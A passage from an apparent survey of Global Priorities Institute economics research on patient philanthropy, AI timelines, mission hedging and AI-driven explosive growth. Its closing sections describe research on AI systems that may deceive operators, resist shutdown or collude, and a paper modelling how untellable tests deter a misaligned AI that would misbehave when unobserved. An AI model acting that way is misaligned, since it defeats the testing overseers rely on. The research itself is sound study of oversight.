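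Strict loyalty to the founder can also leave a fund devoted to a problem much of which has gone away, as with a London charity for poor Scots. MacAskill suggested a committee that replaces one member at a time, which might let a fund's aims change slowly without letting any single successor take control of it.

### Is this century unusually influential?

Waiting is a mistake if the best opportunities are here now. Parfit wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that humanity was living at the hinge of history, because its actions over the next few centuries would decide whether it survived. MacAskill argued against this in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020). He defined one time as more influential than another if an altruist would rather have extra resources go to direct work at the first time than at the second. He argued that if humanity may last for 10,000 more centuries, the chance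 that this century is the most influential looks like one in 10,000 before considering the evidence. He also argued that people have become better able to shape the future as their knowledge has grown, so later generations will probably be better at it still.

Mogensen replied in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2022) that this definition of influence is ambiguous, and he criticised both arguments. The figure of one in 10,000 depends on treating all centuries alike. If every century has a 1 per cent chance of settling humanity's future for good, the chance that this is the decisive one is a hundred times higher.

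A donor can also have good reason to spend now even if they don't live at the hinge of history. In the worked example, with a 1 per cent chance of loss, waiting a century multiplies the good done by 2.7. An opportunity that does more than 2.7 times as much good as ordinary giving is therefore worth taking today, unless an equally good one is likely to arise later. Many centuries could offer such an opportunity. But Trammell fairly pointed out that if the hinge lasts two or three centuries, a donor living in it still has time to save for its most important year.

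### AI as a deadline

Early transformative AI could end a donor's opportunity by destroying humanity or by solving the problem she was saving for, so the example treats it as a higher chance of loss. If AI that would end the opportunity is equally likely to arrive in each year, and has an even chance of arriving within 35 years, the yearly chance is 2 per cent and waiting gains nothing. If it has an even chance of arriving within ten years, the yearly chance is about 7 per cent, and a gift delayed by a decade does only 61 per cent as much good as one made now.

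AI might also raise the return on savings, but if faster growth raises incomes along with interest rates, ηg rises with r and the gap between them is still ρ. The higher return then does not by itself strengthen the case for saving. Trammell also thought that AI might make property and institutions far more secure, which would favour saving. His overall view in 2020 was that expecting AI within a decade favours spending now, but that the answer is unclear if AI is expected later.

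Donors have a further reason to spend early if money can reduce a danger. If nobody could prevent a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, donors would just subtract it from the gain from waiting. But if research can lower the risk, early spending can also make extinction less likely in the years before later money would be spent.

Work on the timing of safety research mostly favours an early start. In *Allocating Risk Mitigation across Time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for giving extra attention to risks that might come soon, because people in the future will also work on later risks. Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that building up a field is most useful early, while work that depends on the details of a danger is better done once those details are clear. Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer modelled a funder who builds up research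 and influence before AI arrives at an unknown date, and concluded in a 2022 forum post that "we should probably be spending more now".

### A fund that waits

Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs promise money to good causes, put Trammell's idea into practice in late 2021. *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* described a special trust with $1 million in starting money. Founders Pledge hoped to turn the trust into a separate charity. The fund first puts donations into a low-cost global share index. Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page describes it as "primarily an investment account" until an extraordinary need or opportunity arises, perhaps centuries from now.

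The fund was still waiting in 2025. It makes one small grant a year to stay in practice, and Founders Pledge reported that the 2025 grant went to METR, which measures how fast AI capabilities are advancing. The choice suits a patient fund, which needs to know when to stop waiting, but the grant's small size shows that the fund's managers did not treat AI as a reason to spend heavily that year.

Criticism of waiting continued that December, when Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagined giving $10 billion to poor people who invest it at 7 per cent until 2126, when it would be worth about $8.7 trillion. People in poverty could invest any gift this way, but most would surely rather spend it, and a donor who waits overrides that choice. A supporter of patience can answer that the people who would benefit in 2126 have no say in the choice. Critics also argue that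 problems may disappear. If someone finds a cheap way to eradicate malaria in 2076, a donor who is saving until 2126 to fight it will be too late. She could switch to another cause, but perhaps not one as good.

Most of these arguments concern poverty and health, where donors can estimate how costs change. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a recent forum post arguing for waiting, concedes that there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. For AI safety, changes in that cost may matter more than the interest rate.

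### Mission hedging

A donor who waits must choose which assets to hold. One strategy, mission hedging, is to pick assets that pay most when her cause most needs money. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, which is on the reading list of all three agendas, Brigitte Roth Tran showed that a foundation may do best to own more of an industry it opposes than an ordinary investor would.

Suppose a donor with $100 million thinks that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that a dollar spent on AI safety does three times as much good if progress is fast. A neutral investment will be worth $150 million either way. AI shares will be worth $200 million if progress is fast and $100 million if it is slow, so both investments have the same expected value in dollars. If a dollar does one unit of good when progress is slow, the neutral investment yields 300 million units of good on average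 and the AI shares yield 350 million.

The hedge works only if money is more useful when progress is fast. But employees and founders of AI companies would also be richer then, and if they give generously, safety research may run short of researchers before it runs short of money. If a dollar did half as much good under fast progress, the AI shares would do 11 per cent less good than the neutral investment.

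Founding an AI company, the example in the Global Priorities Institute's 2017 agenda, is a riskier hedge than buying shares, because the founder may speed up the progress she is worried about. Buying existing shares from another investor affects the company much less. But if share prices rise only after dangerous systems are in use, the shareholder's gains will come too late for the research they were supposed to fund.

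## Will artificial intelligence speed up economic growth?

Output per person in Western countries has grown more than twentyfold over the past two centuries, or only about 1.5 per cent a year. In 2020, Greaves and colleagues asked whether the world economy might switch to a much faster or slower growth rate, and whether AI could cause it to speed up. The economists they cited disagreed widely.

Robin Hanson expected the largest increase in growth. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he divided two million years of estimated world output into hunting, farming and industrial eras, with output growing roughly a hundred times faster in each era than in the one before. Another jump of that size would make output double in days. In a 2020 working paper, David Roodman fitted 12,000 years of output to a model in which a larger economy grows faster, and the median projection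 reached infinite output in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that growth is unstable, not as a forecast.

Robert Gordon predicted in 2014 that growth in American output per person would slow from 2 per cent a year, its average from 1891 to 2007, to 0.9 per cent a year over the next 25 to 40 years, as the population aged and gains in education slowed. William Nordhaus argued in 2015 that if computers were about to cause explosive growth, productivity should be accelerating and capital should be earning a fast-growing share of income. He looked for early signs like these and found most of them missing.

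Past accelerations are weak evidence about the future unless their cause could return. Michael Kremer explained them by a loop in which more people have more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and the larger population has still more ideas. This loop broke down when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restart it, because people can turn extra output into more computers. Hanson modelled something like this in 2001. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) report in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that output in that model grows by 4.3 per cent a year until machines become cheap enough to do most jobs, and then by about 40 per cent a year.

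### When machines can do any job

Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, surveyed the theory for GPI in *Economic growth under transformative AI* (2020). They wrote partly for readers with no background in economics and set out a long table of possibilities, from lower output to infinite output. They shortened the survey over several revisions and published it in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. By then they had reached the firmer conclusion that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

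At present, capital and labour are complements. A second excavator is little use to a builder with one driver, so adding machines without adding workers soon stops raising output. Lasting growth has come from technology that makes workers more productive. Now suppose that machines can do any job equally well. Output becomes

Y = AK + BL

where K is capital, L is labour, and A and B are their productivities. People can now use output to build machines, and each new machine adds as much output as the last. If capital produces half its own value each year and society reinvests 40 per cent of output, capital grows by about 20 per cent a year before wear and tear. This requires no new inventions.

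If A also improves, the growth rate keeps rising, which Trammell and Korinek called a Type I growth explosion. In a Type II explosion, output would reach infinity at a finite date. For example, if output takes 20 years to double, then 10, then 5, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years. Physics rules out infinite output, so the question is how far the economy could follow such a path before something ran short.

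Natural resources might run short first, but they account for less than 5 per cent of income today, and humanity uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight. If resources keep a 5 per cent share and machines can replace everything else, output in Trammell and Korinek's formula grows 20 times as fast as technology. It grows 1.5 times as fast when the workforce is fixed and capital receives a third of income. If technology improves by 1 per cent a year, growth therefore rises from 1.5 per cent to 20 per cent a year and stays there. But if machines prove a poor replacement for resources, the share of income going to resources will rise and growth will eventually slow.

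### When AI does the research

The effects of automating research are less certain. In the standard model, technology grows at a rate proportional to R^λ / A^φ, where R is research effort and A is the level of technology. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

If AI does the research, R depends on the stock of computers, which grows with output and therefore with technology. Each advance then leads to more research but also makes the next advance harder. If λ is greater than φ, the first effect is stronger and growth explodes, even if people still have to produce the goods. If λ is smaller, the feedback from technology to research weakens over time and growth does not explode. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that λ/φ is about a third for the American economy. With population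 growth of 1 per cent a year, automating research would then raise the long-run growth rate of technology from 0.33 to only 0.5 per cent a year.

Growth explodes more easily if capital also takes over part of production. Let α be the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 per cent. It is about 0.33 today. With automated research, Trammell and Korinek's condition for explosive growth becomes α > 1 − λ/φ, so the answer depends heavily on which estimate of λ/φ is right:

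| Basis of the estimate | λ/φ | α must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| American economy | about 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Same, allowing for a fall in researchers' average ability | about 0.6 | 0.4 |
| AI software | above 1 | no minimum |
| Semiconductors | about 5 | no minimum |

The adjustment in the second row matters because a laboratory can run many copies of its best model, whereas a growing profession has to hire less able people. The last two rows are less secure because they depend on the assumptions that each field advanced without help from other fields and that software can keep improving without new real-world data.

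AI could still produce a large temporary burst of research. Trammell and Korinek calculated that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity was doubling every ten months. But some experiments have to be done in sequence, however many researchers there are. Firms may also invest less in new products if AI helps competitors replace those products sooner.

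### What happens to wages

Labour's share of income falls towards zero in most cases where machines replace workers in production, but wages can still rise. If output grows twentyfold while labour's share falls from 60 per cent to 6 per cent, workers as a group earn twice as much as before.

If machines are perfect substitutes for people, building more of them leaves wages unchanged. If machines differ slightly from people, building more of them makes human work more valuable, and wages rise. Wages can also fall if investors can choose between tools for workers and robots that work alone. As robots improve, investors buy fewer tools, so workers produce less. With α at a third in the part of the economy that employs people, wages fall if robots improve more than twice as fast as the technology that helps workers. Wages are more likely to fall if land is scarce.

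Some demand for human workers would probably remain, for example in childcare, sport and religious services. Trammell and Korinek point out that spending on horses never fell to zero after cars arrived. But there are far fewer working horses than there used to be, so the comparison offers limited reassurance.

### The tasks AI cannot do

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, gives the main reason to doubt that AI will cause explosive growth. Growth may depend less on what AI does well than on essential tasks it cannot improve. For example, if AI reads a hospital's scans a hundred times faster, patients who need surgery still have to wait for a surgeon.

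Suppose that output depends on two tasks, each at a level of 1, and AI improves one of them a hundredfold. If output is the geometric mean of the two, it rises to 10. If it is the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the slower task, it rises to only 1.98, and even an infinite improvement could not take it past 2. This limit could explain why a long history of automation has brought steady growth. In the harmonic case with plentiful capital, automating 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year raises output by about 2 per cent a year, even when machines already do nearly everything.

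The two-task example assumes that nobody changes jobs. If workers can move from the improved task to the slow one, the same hundredfold gain raises output to 3.3. With more tasks, the effect can be much larger. Erdil and Besiroglu considered a case in which AI does nine-tenths of all tasks at almost no cost and everyone moves to the remaining tenth. Each remaining task gets ten times as much labour, and the other tasks no longer limit output, so output rises a hundredfold. This would add less than 5 per cent a year if spread over a century, but if it happened within 17 years, growth would exceed 30 per cent a year, which is Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth.

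The calculation assumes almost unlimited machine labour. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledged that all the computers in the world in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million simulated workers. They therefore also asked how cheap a digital worker would have to be for growth to become explosive without any new technology. At their estimate of $15,000 per worker, reinvesting 20 per cent of output would be enough. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed, the cost rises to $150,000 and society would have to reinvest all its output. But hardware prices were halving every two and a half years, so about eight years of progress would bring the cost back down to $15,000.

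They thought regulation was unlikely to prevent explosive growth. England once banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but people smuggled out both. Overall, they estimated roughly even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warned against high confidence because the models were being used to predict growth far outside the range of the data they had been tested on.

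### Faster AI, ordinary growth

AI's abilities have advanced much faster than the economy. In 2025, METR found that the length of tasks AI systems could complete was doubling about every seven months. By November 2026, it estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months for a largely software-based set of tasks. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. This makes automated AI research more plausible, but coding is only part of research, and laboratories still have to wait for experiments to finish.

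Growth has not responded in the same way. Trammell and Korinek reported that updating Nordhaus's tests to 2025 did not change his conclusions: capital and labour were still complements, and the growth rate was not rising. However, economic statistics may give little warning of an explosion that starts inside research laboratories, so this evidence counts more against an explosion already under way than against one in the next few years.

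*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works out what different assumptions about AI would mean for the American economy by 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude, published the paper. In the modest scenario, AI makes GDP 1.6 per cent higher than it would otherwise be. In the substantial scenario the gain is 8.3 per cent, close to the figure implied by the median answers in a survey of 10,980 American adults. In the extreme scenario the gain is 32 per cent, and GDP is growing by 15 per cent a year in 2030. Wages in office and professional work are then 11.5 per cent lower than without AI, while other wages are 34 per cent higher, because the model does not include rapid progress in robotics.

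Even in the extreme scenario, new ideas from AI research add well under 1 per cent to labour productivity by 2030, because physical tasks still hold research back and ideas take time to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues regard this estimate as a lower bound because they left out some of the feedback between research and automation. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The muted effects on employment so far are consistent with both a modest scenario and the early years of an extreme one.

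### What investors seem to expect

Investors have to act on their expectations, so asset prices may reveal them. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) proposed watching long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Mazlish listed GPI as an affiliation. By the Ramsey rule, people who expect to be much richer will save only if the return is high, and people who expect extinction have little reason to save. Either belief should raise rates, so a high rate would not show which one investors held.

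Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and inflation forecasts for 89 countries. Higher expected growth was associated with higher long-term real rates. In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time, or markets were badly underestimating it.

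Low interest rates are much better evidence that investors do not confidently expect AI to speed up growth than that they see no substantial chance of it. With ρ at 2 per cent, η at 1 and normal growth of 2 per cent, the interest rate on a 30-year bond is 4 per cent. It would rise to about 13 per cent if investors were certain that growth would jump to 30 per cent after 20 years, but only to 4.3 per cent if they thought the chance was one in ten. The effects of ordinary economic news could easily hide a rise that small.

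Faster growth from AI may not raise interest rates. Caleb Maresca built a model in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Investors in the model differ from one another, so average growth need not determine what they will pay for a safe bond. For example, if AI enriches shareholders and threatens wages, people who depend on wages may save more.

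In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined American government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Investors may have become less optimistic about growth, become less worried about extinction, or expected AI to improve the government's finances, which would make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi could not tell these explanations apart, but their results suggest that bond investors pay attention to AI.

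*Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices* (2024), by Susana Campos-Martins of GPI, identifies days when the shares of major American AI companies became volatile together, then removes shocks that hit every industry. The remaining shocks occurred around acquisitions, product launches, new versions and regulation. They show which news mattered to the industry, but they don't forecast economic growth, because volatility may reflect hope of profits or fear of new rules. Even rising share prices would be hard to interpret because, as Chow and colleagues pointed out, faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them.

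Companies' spending is a more direct sign of confidence. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 were roughly double that. Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match this spending. Their managers' confidence could be misplaced.

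### From growth to the behaviour of AI systems

AI had a small place among the economics questions in the Global Priorities Institute's 2020 agenda. The institute's *Economics Research Agenda* (2024) has 38 questions, seven of them in two sections on AI. One question in the section on the economics of AI is whether bottlenecks could prevent explosive growth. The others concern inequality, the power of AI companies, and how governments should regulate a technology when they can learn about its dangers only by letting people use it.

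The other section, on modelling artificial agents, treats delegating work to an AI system as a new kind of principal-agent problem, because the system's aims may differ from the user's. The Global Priorities Institute asked how to give such systems a reason to report truthfully, and how to monitor them as they take on more work. It also asked how to model systems with no incentive to resist or deceive their operators, including when an operator wants to shut them down, and whether AI systems that can simulate one another would collude more easily.

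*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (2024), a GPI working paper by Eric Olav Chen, Alexis Ghersengorin and Sami Petersen, addresses part of this problem. In its model, someone wants to use an AI system that may have conflicting aims, and she can neither punish it nor restrict its options. But she can run simulated tasks and make the system forget them, so it cannot tell a test from the real task. Testing exposes some misaligned systems before she uses them and gives the rest a reason to behave well once in use.

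Suppose a misaligned system gains 10 by misbehaving on the real job, 1 by doing the job properly, and nothing if it fails a test. It can't tell the tests from the real job, so it can choose only how often to misbehave. With no tests, it always misbehaves. With one test, its best choice is to misbehave 44 per cent of the time, and with four tests, 11 per cent. With nine or more, it never misbehaves. These results depend on the tests being convincing, and it is much easier to make a convincing test for writing a report than for running a power station.
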